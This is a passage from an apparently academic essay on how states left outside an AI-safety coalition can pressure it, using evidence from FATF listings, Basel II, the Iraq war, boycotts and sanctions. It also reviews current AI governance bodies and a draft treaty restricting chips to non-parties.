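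FATF has made other concessions to outsiders. It invited the Cayman Islands and Senegal to its October 2024 plenary as guests, its first such invitation to jurisdictions outside its membership. The U.S. Treasury reports that FATF also changed its procedures to deal with governments that use its standards as a pretext to obstruct charities.

It is hard to know how much of this came from outsiders' arguments, because members had their own reasons to concentrate on large financial centres. During an earlier review of the rules, Britain and others supported a plan to scrutinise any FATF member with even one low score on effectiveness, but some of the members it would have affected blocked it. Criticism that the lists fall mainly on poor countries led FATF to ease the rules for them, but not to adopt this stricter test for rich ones.

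### How much a listing costs

FATF cannot give banks orders, but Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that it gets results through markets. If banks and investors trust the assessor, they treat a listed country as risky and may restrict its access to capital. Governments that compete for capital then have a reason to reform. National regulators also alert banks to the listings. After the October 2026 plenary, a US Treasury bureau told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

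Governments fear the lists. One official told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". The financial damage is harder to establish. Morse found that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by roughly 14 per cent, but gaps in the data left only ten of 47 listed countries in the statistical model. With the fuller sample, the estimated fall is about 2 per cent and no longer statistically significant. One likely explanation is that banks already use many other lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so a warning about a whole country may add little.

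A more recent study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), does find harm. It estimates that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. It also tests for a sudden change when FATF published its decision, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss reversed after a country left the list, perhaps because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Testing for a change at publication isolates the effect of the announcement better than the earlier designs did, but it misses losses during the evaluation, when banks may already be pulling back. The exact figures should be treated with caution because estimates have varied so much with the sample, but a listing probably does some harm to countries that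 depend on foreign banks.

The harm also reaches people who had no part in the hearing. Just Security reports that grey-listing often leads donors and commercial banks to treat a whole country as high-risk, which can suddenly slow or stop payments to civil society groups. The reviewers meet the government but not the charities that lose funding. If the coalition rated countries on AI safety, N's hospitals could likewise lose suppliers because of a rating that only N's government had been able to contest. Suppliers would return more slowly than the rating would be corrected, so N would gain much more from a hearing before publication than from one afterwards.

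### Who comments on banking rules

FATF reviews one country at a time, whereas the Basel Committee consults on general rules. The Committee's members came from thirteen mostly rich countries when it wrote the bank capital standards known as Basel II, between 1999 and 2004. It published its drafts for anyone to comment on, and the January 2001 version drew more than 250 responses.

Anyone could comment on the Committee's standards, but large banks submitted most of the comments, as Stewart reports, and NGOs did not take part in any substantial way. NGOs had spent heavily on opposing genetically modified food but hardly anything on bank regulation, although consumers collectively had a great deal at stake. NGOs from rich countries also tend to take part in global rule-making more often and more effectively than those from poor countries. A bank can calculate what a capital rule will cost it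 and hire specialists to object, while the benefits of a safer banking system are spread over millions of people, few of whom would read the draft.

After complaints that the 2001 draft would make loans to small firms too expensive, the Committee reduced the capital that banks had to hold against those loans. In October 2003, after banks objected, it also rewrote its treatment of losses that banks already expect and allow for in their prices. But comments were only one source of pressure. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had called the draft unacceptable because of its effect on small firms, and Germany had a seat on the Committee. Comparing the drafts with the comments can show that the Committee made a change somebody requested, but not whether it would have made the change anyway. The comparison also misses any influence that came before the first draft.

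Non-members gained less. Supervisors in poorer countries had argued that the rules were too complicated for their banks. In 2003 the Committee added an annex that collected the simplest options, which made the rules easier to use but created no new option. China, which nobody could force to adopt Basel II, announced the same year that it would keep the older standard for the time being. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Committee admitted China, India and other large economies as members. They probably won a say more through their growing economic weight than through their comments.

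Frequent comments do not guarantee influence, even for banks. The political scientist Kevin Young, in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), found that banking groups had extraordinary access to the Committee during Basel II but often failed to get what they asked for. Pagliari and Young, in *Leveraged Interests* (2014), argue that financial firms have more influence when businesses outside finance support them. A regulator can more easily dismiss a bank's objection as self-interest if no one else shares it. N's comments on the chip rules might likewise carry more weight if hospitals and universities inside the coalition made the same point.

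### Whether fair procedure wins public approval

Stewart's argument depends on openness making a body's decisions more acceptable to others. Researchers can test part of this assumption with survey experiments. They randomly assign people different descriptions of an institution to read, then ask them to rate it. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the descriptions.

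Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, ran such an experiment in four countries in different parts of the world, covering economic, security and climate organisations. Better procedures and better results each led people to consider an organisation more legitimate. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security ones, so a coalition that the public sees as a security body might gain less approval from good procedure.

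People who approve of an institution may still not accept a decision they dislike. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) used a large number of experiments to test whether fair procedures make people more willing to accept decisions by democratic governments. Fair procedures had some effect, but acceptance depended far more on whether people liked the outcome. If the same holds internationally, a hearing would do little to make N's residents accept a refusal of chips. It might work better on people in third countries, who lose nothing from the refusal and may judge it mainly by how the coalition reached it. The critics' fear that procedure legitimises domination is therefore more plausible for these bystanders than for N's residents.

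These experiments measure what people think after reading a short text. They do not show whether a government would cooperate more with a regime it considered fairer, or whether officials would change a decision to win approval. Participants are usually ordinary citizens, but regulators and ministers decide whether to adopt a foreign standard, and they have other interests to protect.

### A direct test

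None of these designs compares decisions made after a hearing with similar decisions made without one. An export-control office could run this comparison because it handles many orders. Officials would record a provisional decision on every order. The office would then randomly choose half of the applicants facing refusal, send them the draft reasons and consider their replies before deciding. The other half would receive a decision first and a hearing straight afterwards, so everyone could still respond. If the office refused far fewer applicants in the first group than it initially refused in the second, the hearings would have caused the difference.

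The office should also record which applicants came from states with powerful allies. Outside assessors who did not know the applicants' nationality could judge whether officials had withdrawn the least justified refusals or given way to whoever complained most loudly.

This method would not work for N's complaint of exposure, because a coalition rarely sets its licensing threshold and cannot do so at random. Nor would it work well for FATF, which reviews too few countries for a useful experiment. But FATF has years of draft reports, replies from governments and final decisions. Independent researchers could use these to count how often a reply changed a draft, and whether replies worked as well for countries without allies in the plenary. The researchers would still not know what reviewers would have written if they had expected no reply. Even so, this would be much better evidence than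 is available now, and FATF and the countries concerned could make it possible by agreeing to open the files.

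## Pressure from peers, public opinion, funders and markets

Suppose the coalition hears State N's arguments and still refuses to sell it chips. N can then try to pressure the coalition, without needing a tribunal or the coalition's permission. It can ask other governments to object, campaign for public sympathy, look for allies among the coalition's funders, or encourage customers and investors to go elsewhere.

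The most powerful states are the hardest to hold accountable in these ways because they rarely depend on other people's money or markets, as Grant and Keohane found. Keohane judges that extremely powerful states are almost immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it. An AI coalition would probably include at least one such state.

### The attempt to prevent the Iraq war

France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and millions of people around the world marched against it on 15 February. The United States, Britain and Spain sought UN Security Council approval for the use of force but gave up in March because they lacked the nine votes they needed and France had threatened a veto. The invasion began within days.

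The critics could only withhold their approval, and the United States could fight without it. NATO's 1999 attack on Serbia had also weakened their case. The attack broke the UN Charter, but an independent commission still called it legitimate because its purpose was to protect an innocent population. That precedent made it easier for American leaders to claim that the Security Council did not have final authority.

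The United States wanted access through Turkey more than it wanted approval. It planned to send about 62,000 troops through the country to attack Iraq from the north, and it offered billions of dollars in aid in return. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of the plan, but 19 abstentions left it just short of the required majority. Turkey's refusal did not prevent the war, but it forced the United States to attack mainly from the south.

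The United States probably lost financial support by defying other governments over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Foreign governments had covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States, but American taxpayers paid nearly all of the country's costs for the 2003 war. The comparison is imperfect, because the Gulf states had more reason to pay when Iraq had just invaded one of them. Keohane also describes how the United States was trying to repair its reputation by 2005, when it accepted a central UN role in tsunami relief and agreed that the International Criminal Court might have jurisdiction over crimes in Sudan. These gestures came two years after the invasion and did not undo it.

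A bad reputation hurts a powerful state only when others act on it. *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China* (Aris, 2026) reports a survey of 94,146 people in 98 countries that found opinion of the United States at its lowest recorded level. That does the United States little harm if foreign governments keep buying American weapons and software.

### Disagreement among members

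N may do better with the coalition's other members than with its strongest one. But members with the same interests may collude against outsiders, so N needs a member that has its own reason to object.

The Soviet Union once benefited from a disagreement among the countries that restricted exports to it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through COCOM, a committee with no founding treaty. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The Europeans pressed the American government because they themselves wanted the gas and the business.

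N could seek allies among members whose firms lose sales because of the export bar. Such an ally may be unreliable, since it might stop objecting if the coalition compensated its firms or let them sell to a richer customer, and N would still have no chips.

### When public criticism works

Foreign criticism can also put pressure on a government through its own citizens, an effect Keohane calls "ripple effects". It gives a policy's domestic opponents arguments and moral support, and it worries other people who care about their country's reputation. The American public reacted mildly to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo Bay, but stronger reactions abroad kept the issue alive in the United States. This kind of pressure depends on critics reaching people who can influence the government.

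UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists involved in climate negotiations, of whom 77 per cent favoured naming and shaming and 57 per cent expected it to have a substantial effect. These experts know the negotiations well, but their expectations are weaker evidence than records of how governments responded to criticism. Snyder (2019) concludes that research on human rights shaming has found mixed results that depend heavily on conditions.

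Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* compared the human rights records of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. The study counted criticism from Amnesty International, the Western news media and the UN Commission on Human Rights, and examined each government's conduct the following year. Governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but rarely reduced killings and torture. Each additional source of criticism was followed by a torture score about 0.05 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 2.

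That increase is very small, and the criticism may not have caused it, since critics may have picked governments whose conduct was already getting worse. The improvement in political rights was too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis, although it was somewhat clearer when Hafner-Burton allowed for the politics of who gets criticised. A government may lack control over its police, or it may hold an election to satisfy foreigners and use violence to make sure it wins. Kinzelbach and Lehmann (2015), in *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights*, likewise warn that governments may make a concession and then restrict other rights. The coalition could similarly publish its criteria for chip sales and then tighten them.

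Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, though they measure opinions rather than government decisions. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked Americans to imagine that their country had promised to cut carbon emissions by 25 per cent. They randomly varied how much of the promise the government kept, whether foreign countries criticised it and how it replied. Criticism reduced approval of the government when it had kept part of its promise, but had little effect when it had kept all or none of it, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. An apology substantially weakened the effect of the criticism, while a defiant reply did little to change opinion at home.

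Criticism from a rival can increase support for the government it targets. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) surveyed 1,163 people in China in 2021. Participants chose which of three news stories they wanted to read, and then received either an entertainment story or an account of harsh American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19. The criticism had little effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, who tended to be more nationalist, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8 points. A government can therefore benefit from broadcasting foreign criticism to people who would otherwise ignore it.

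The same readers also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into how China had first handled the outbreak. So a surge of loyalty doesn't necessarily make people oppose scrutiny. N might get further by asking for an independent inquiry than by attacking the coalition's leaders.

Whether a government accepts criticism also depends on who makes it. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments comment on one another's human rights records, and each chooses which recommendations to accept. They made about 41,000 recommendations in the first twenty sessions. Governments under review accepted 96 per cent of the mildest ones but only 56 per cent of those that demanded a change in behaviour. States were gentler with their political allies, but a state under review was more likely to accept a demand from an ally than a similar one from a less friendly state. Accepting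 a recommendation is only a promise, so these figures may overstate how much governments changed.

In the University of Chicago's *When does shaming work*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman explains why governments often don't use their influence over friends. Criticising a friend puts a valuable relationship at risk, while criticising a rival carries little risk and may even be popular at home. Governments therefore use shaming most where it is least likely to help. This pattern may not hold on every issue, since Tingley and Tomz found no significant advantage for allies in their climate experiments.

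N's own accusations would probably carry little weight with the coalition's citizens, especially if their governments described N as a rival. N should try to persuade a friendly state to speak for it and focus on promises that the coalition has partly kept. If the coalition had announced an exemption for hospitals but approved only a few orders, its citizens might listen to the criticism. If the coalition had never promised N anything, they would have less reason to feel embarrassed.

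Public pressure is better suited to protecting N from dangerous models than to getting it chips. The coalition's citizens don't suffer when N's hospitals lack chips, but a dangerous model trained in their own country could harm them as well as people in N. They can vote against the officials who license the model and sometimes sue its developer. N could supply them with evidence and expert criticism, though their government might be able to reduce the risk to them without reducing the risk to N.

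N also can't count on attention. In 2000, eleven countries received the worst score in Hafner-Burton's data for killings, torture and similar abuses, but only three of them were among the ten countries that Amnesty criticised most, which also included Britain and the United States. *Does defiance work* (2026) finds that a defiant government can also reduce the foreign pressure that local campaigners depend on, even if defiance does not improve its image. The coalition might therefore outlast N's campaign even if its reputation stays poor.

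### Who can withhold money

Funders can press an institution when it needs their money, cannot easily get it elsewhere and is able to do what they ask. These conditions held at the United Nations in the 1980s, when the United States was responsible for 25 per cent of the regular budget. Under a 1985 American law, the United States would reduce its contribution to 20 per cent unless large contributors got more control over spending. The following year the General Assembly agreed that a committee would seek consensus on the budget, which gave the largest contributors much more influence. A 1999 American law offered $926 million towards the country's overdue payments in return for further changes, and in December 2000 the Assembly cut the American share of the regular budget to 22 per cent.

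The same tactic failed at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency. In 2011 its members voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine, and American law then required the United States to stop its payments, which made up 22 per cent of the budget. UNESCO cut its programmes but did not expel Palestine. The United States lost its vote in 2013 because it had not paid, which illustrates Keohane's point in 2003 that sanctions often hurt those who impose them too.

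Outsiders who do not fund an institution cannot threaten to withhold money from it, but they may persuade a funder to do so. After the protests over the Narmada dams in India, campaigners took their case to the US Congress. Barney Frank, who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, made it clear in 1993 that new money for the World Bank's fund for poor countries depended on reform. The Bank created its Inspection Panel that year.

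N would find this harder, because legislators who support the export bar have no reason to cut the coalition's budget over it. N again has a better chance of getting help with its exposure to dangerous models. A legislature worried about those models could refuse to fund the coalition's secretariat until the secretariat inspected developers properly, which would also benefit N. But if no other body was inspecting developers, cutting the secretariat's budget could increase the danger.

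N could also withhold things other than money, such as information about smugglers or permission to use its territory. This negotiation constraint would help N only if the coalition needed what N had and could not get it elsewhere.

### Customers and investors

Keohane notes that people discuss boycotts more often than they carry them out. Even against a famous brand, a boycott works best when customers can easily buy from someone else. The prospect of a boycott may also improve conduct. Oil tankers owned by brand-name companies are, on average, safer than those owned by companies unknown to the public.

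In 1995 Shell had the British government's approval to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace claimed that the installation contained 5,000 tonnes of oil. Many German drivers, who had no vote in Britain, stopped buying from Shell, and some of its German stations reported losing a fifth or more of their sales. The boycott led Shell to abandon the plan on 20 June, the same day that the British prime minister was defending it in parliament.

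N would like to do the same to a developer with a licence to train a dangerous model. But Greenpeace had greatly overestimated the oil, so its success also shows that a boycott can punish a company over a false claim. A court would at least have had to examine the evidence before ruling against Shell. N might face the opposite problem, since consumers could easily dismiss a real danger they did not understand.

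In the 1990s, campaigners criticized Nike over how its suppliers in poor countries treated their workers. Grant and Keohane point out that Nike had not necessarily broken any law. In 1998 it promised to raise the minimum age for workers making its shoes to 18 and to apply American air-quality standards in the factories. Real wages at the Indonesian factories that campaigners targeted rose relative to those at other plants, with no significant loss of jobs, although smaller factories became more likely to close.

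A chip-maker is harder to boycott than Nike because most people never buy its advanced processors directly. If it has more orders than it can fill, it can also replace any customer that leaves. A boycott would work better against a developer that sells AI services to the public and has close competitors. The developer could change how it trains its models, but it couldn't lift the coalition's export bar, so a boycott is better suited to complaints about exposure to the risks of training than to complaints about being denied exports.

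Investors can put pressure on governments as well as companies. In July 1985, during a state of emergency in South Africa, Chase Manhattan Bank stopped renewing its short-term loans to borrowers there, and other banks followed. In September, South Africa suspended repayment of about $14 billion of the roughly $24 billion it owed foreigners. By contrast, campaigns to make universities and pension funds sell shares in companies with South African business had little visible effect on share prices, because other investors were willing to buy.

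The banks could hurt South Africa because it needed them to renew its loans and had few other lenders. But they acted largely from fear of losing their money, and the crisis was only one of several pressures on the government, which began to dismantle apartheid some years later. Lenders would have much less power over a large, rich member of the coalition that borrows in its own currency. Developers that need to raise large amounts of capital are more exposed to financial pressure, but N would have to convince their shareholders that an accident or a lawsuit could cost them money.

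### Building a rival institution

Keohane's 2003 article explains why excluded states may stop complaining and build their own institution. In world politics, few arrangements about who may influence whom last long. States that think an arrangement puts them at a disadvantage will try to change or overturn it if they have the resources. A rival institution lets them leave, and it may also lead the original institution to offer them better terms.

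Many developing countries thought that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, served rich countries, and some did not belong to it. In 1964 they helped to establish the UN Conference on Trade and Development, where they had a majority. The following year GATT's members agreed to add a chapter on development, in which rich countries said they did not expect equal concessions from poor ones. Most of the chapter's promises were too weak for poor countries to enforce. The UN conference gave these countries a stronger collective voice, but GATT still controlled access to the largest markets.

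China had more to offer when it proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. In 2010, members of the International Monetary Fund had agreed to give large developing economies more votes, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. China's new bank opened the next month with 57 founding members and $100 billion of authorised capital. Britain, France and Germany joined despite American objections. The threat of competition may have encouraged Congress to act, but the timing is weak evidence of this because American officials had been asking for its approval for years. China was already an IMF member and had far more money than most outsiders.

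The two cases suggest that a rival institution needs to supply much of what the original does and to attract states that matter to the original. A group of excluded states could quickly set up a forum to discuss AI safety, and together they might get more attention than N would alone, but they couldn't create a supply of advanced chips as quickly. If they succeeded, denial would matter less, but exposure could get worse, because two groups of states would then be training powerful models and each might fear falling behind the other. The new institution would also have its own outsiders.

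### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example helps to explain why so many of these efforts fail. Suppose that a regime gains 10 units of money or political advantage by disregarding outsiders rather than taking them into account. If there is a 0.25 probability that the outsiders respond with a sanction that makes the regime lose 8 units, its expected loss is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Disregarding them still gives the regime an expected net gain of 10 − 2 = 8.

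| Situation | Gain from disregard | Probability of sanction | Cost of sanction | Expected cost | Does disregard still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Better information makes the sanction certain | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Three outsiders act together | 10 | 0.25 | 24 | 6 | Yes |
| Three act together, with better information | 10 | 0.5 | 24 | 12 | No |
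| The regime depends heavily on the outsiders | 10 | 0.25 | 48 | 12 | No |
| A milder policy works almost as well | 1.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | No |

Information alone can't reverse the result, because the regime gains more than it would lose even if the sanction were certain. This seriously limits what transparency can achieve, since N could prove that the coalition had treated it unfairly and the coalition might still prefer to accept the criticism. Coordination makes the sanction larger and may make it more likely, since each outsider will be more willing to act if others share the burden. The same sanction also does more damage when the regime depends more on those imposing it.

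N could also reduce what the coalition gains by disregarding it. If N accepted inspections that made misuse unlikely, the coalition might get nearly all the security it wanted while still selling chips to N's hospitals. Even a weak sanction could then be enough to sway the coalition. This may be the most practical approach for a small state, but inspections will not help if the coalition's real aim is to keep N's industry behind its own.

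The starting probability of 0.25 may itself be too high. If N knows that a loss of 8 will not change the policy, it has little reason to spend resources imposing the sanction, and the coalition can work this out. Backlash would weaken the pressure further. If there is also a probability of 0.5 that N's campaign makes voters rally behind the coalition's leaders, and this is worth 3 to them, the expected loss falls from 2 to 0.5.

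A sanction that follows an accident is even weaker for exposure. If the probability of an accident is 0.1 and N could trace half of all accidents to the developer responsible, a sanction of 8 has an expected cost of only 0.4. N would need a penalty of more than 200 to outweigh a gain of 10, and few developers could pay twenty times their gain. Pressure on a developer before it trains the model is therefore worth more to N than a threat to punish it afterwards.

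### When pressure is only bargaining

The calculation treats all losses alike, so it cannot show whether N is holding the coalition to account or only bargaining. If N bans mineral exports, one way to tell is to ask what would make it lift the ban. If N would lift it in return for chips, even if the coalition went on treating every other outsider arbitrarily, N is bargaining. If N would lift it only when the coalition applied its published criteria equally to everyone, N is appealing to a standard that others could share, but it would still lack a recognised right to judge the coalition.

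The same contributor can withhold money both to hold an organisation to account and to bargain for itself. In 1994 the US Congress withheld part of the country's contribution to the UN until the organisation had an independent office to investigate waste and misconduct, and the General Assembly created one that year. This was close to fiscal accountability, because a contributor was asking how its money was spent. When the United States later withheld money to get its share of the budget reduced, it was mostly bargaining. Other members also objected that the UN Charter obliged it to pay, so it was breaking a rule while claiming to enforce standards.

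Bargaining may still be N's best option. A deal can deliver chips sooner than a campaign for fair criteria, and the chips would help N's patients whatever the deal is called. But the coalition could satisfy N with a private exemption that does nothing for other outsiders. The coalition could also withdraw the exemption once it found another supplier of the mineral, so N would have to keep its bargaining power.

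## Which mechanisms could work for states outside an AI regime

State N's options depend on the kind of regime it faces. A coalition of the two strongest AI powers could control nearly all the advanced chips and ignore most outside pressure. Companies bound only by voluntary promises would have no obligations to N under those promises, but they could lose customers. No existing coalition both licenses training and bars chip sales in the way imagined for N, but governments and companies have set up several looser arrangements, and a group of researchers has drafted a much stricter one.

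### Who belongs to what in December 2026

The narrowest arrangement includes only the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Other states have no part in the channel, although an incident could begin in one of the two countries and cause damage in a third.

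The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments by companies to the American government. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

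China has sponsored a formal organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the United States has not joined. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it as an independent intergovernmental body based there (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38 and said that China, the first to ratify, hoped more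 countries would join (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

The United Nations has the widest membership but little control over the technology. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studies the risks, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance will hold its second meeting in New York in May 2027. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the WAICO launch in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). On 23 November, he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

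### What governments asked for at the United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers.

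Several states wanted to help make the rules for AI. Barbados argued that AI would affect every state, so every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules. South Africa asked for an African stake in them, and Türkiye called for a UN convention. Others were more concerned about access. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable prices, and South Korea proposed a global hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits of AI.

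Some governments distrusted controls altogether. Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

Pakistan came closest to State N's position. Its foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The warning combines N's complaints about exposure and denial.

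Most of the government requests that Jahangir and Hendrix list are for a share in decisions or for the technology itself. None is for a complaints procedure or for reasons when a supplier refuses a sale. This may reflect the occasion, since leaders rarely discuss appeal procedures in a short speech, but it also means that nobody is yet pressing hard for the procedures that global administrative law recommends. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their critical minerals. Neither threatened to withhold them, but the minerals could give both countries bargaining power that most outsiders lack.

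American opposition makes a strong international AI institution unlikely for now, though governments' positions could change quickly after a serious accident. On 23 September, at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards a possible international institution. By the Norwegian government's count, 22 leaders supported it at the launch.

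### A treaty that denies chips to non-members

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition much like the one that excludes N in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI much smarter than people could well cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop developers from making general models more capable, possibly for decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

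The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers had used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

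Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. Parties would also need the technical body's authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. These chips include the processors in modern smartphones, so N's phone importers would depend on the same officials as its AI laboratories.

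A presumption leaves the officials some discretion, so a refusal would be administrative action as Kingsbury and colleagues define it, and procedural duties could apply. But the draft's opening article also denies non-parties any access to chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. The coalition could cite that article to argue that the treaty itself had decided N's case.

None of the draft's fifteen articles lets a non-party contest a refusal. Only a party may raise a concern about another party, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the Council can be asked to adjudicate. The draft does not provide for observers and has no article on how a state joins, although Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join and suggest that economic sanctions might be needed to persuade some of them.

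The draft guarantees outsiders an explanation only when a party takes drastic action against them. Parties could use sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes against any state, including a non-party, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The acting state would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but the draft guarantees no such explanation to a hospital that could not buy a chip.

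The Council would then review whether the action had been necessary and proportionate. This review is unlikely to protect N much. The attacker might be the United States or China, and it could probably block a finding against itself, because Council decisions need consensus and the draft does not require the attacker to recuse itself. Parties would also promise not to retaliate against one another for such measured actions, which would discourage N's friends inside the coalition from helping it. The draft gives the attacked state no right to compensation.

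One provision of the draft might help individuals in N. It protects people who, in good faith, give the coalition credible information about violations, and it does not limit this protection to citizens of parties. A researcher in N who discovered a secret training run could therefore report it in confidence, but the coalition would not have to tell the researcher what it did with the report.

Even joining the regime would give N little control. Ordinary parties do not fund the technical body or vote on amendments, and they attend the Council's discussions only when it selects them. N would gain access to chips, a right to raise disputes and an invitation to a conference every three years.

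### A club of states and companies

The White House accord and the Paris Call suggest how a club of states and companies might work. Its members would make public promises and decide largely for themselves how to keep them. The promises so far concern audits, testing and incident alerts, so they address N's exposure but not its lack of chips. Nvidia takes part in the White House accord, but American export law determines where it may sell its chips, so N would have to complain to the American government about being denied them.

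A club without a treaty gives outsiders no treaty rights, but its companies lack the immunity that protects international organisations, so anyone they harm can try to sue them. Investors, insurers and competitors may also react if a company breaks a promise. All of these people need information to act. An audit helps an outside state only if somebody publishes it, and a company may alert other signatories without alerting that state.

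Pressure on the club could also lead careful companies to promise less if campaigners concentrate on broken promises. Only a company that signed the Paris Call can be criticized for breaking it. N would do better to judge all developers, whatever they have signed, by the same standard, such as whether they promptly told the victims of an incident.

### An open body without the leading powers

N could join an open body that did not include the leading powers, vote on its budget and help choose its head. N would then have the hierarchical, supervisory and fiscal mechanisms that it lacks under the treaty and in the club. However, these mechanisms would apply only to the body, which would neither make advanced chips nor train the most powerful models, and the developers that endanger N would still not be accountable to it.

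Such a body would therefore be more useful for demanding answers from others than for regulating its own members. Its members could pay for a shared laboratory to test foreign models, and they could keep a common register of chip orders that suppliers had refused. If the register showed that an ally with poor security received chips that N could not buy, N would have evidence of unequal treatment even if the coalition published nothing.

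The members could also agree to exclude any AI service whose developer failed to report incidents to them. States can regulate sales on their own territory without the coalition's permission. A developer might abandon N's market to avoid a new duty, but it would be less willing to abandon thirty markets. The agreement would provide the coordination that was needed in the earlier expected-cost calculation, as long as the members made no exceptions for services they particularly wanted.

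WAICO differs from this model because China, one of the two leading AI powers, proposed it and hosts it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an organisation that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Cao and Sun report that China also wants it to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. If this came to include access to Chinese chips or models, membership could ease N's complaint of denial, but it would make N dependent on China.

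WAICO could also give N a place to question China about the models Chinese companies train. The organisation's rules would determine whether China had to answer. Xinhua's report on the agreement mentions no power to license training, control exports or hear complaints.

### The mechanisms compared

The entries for the treaty are based on the text that Scher and colleagues drafted and on what it implies for a non-party. The entries for the club and the open body are inferences from the membership and promises of existing arrangements.

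| What N might use | Treaty coalition | Club of states and companies | Open body without leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | No: the Council appoints and can recall the technical body's head | No: managers answer to their own boards | Yes, but only over the body's staff |
| Supervisory | No: the United States and China supervise | No: host governments may check the promises | Yes, but only over the body itself |
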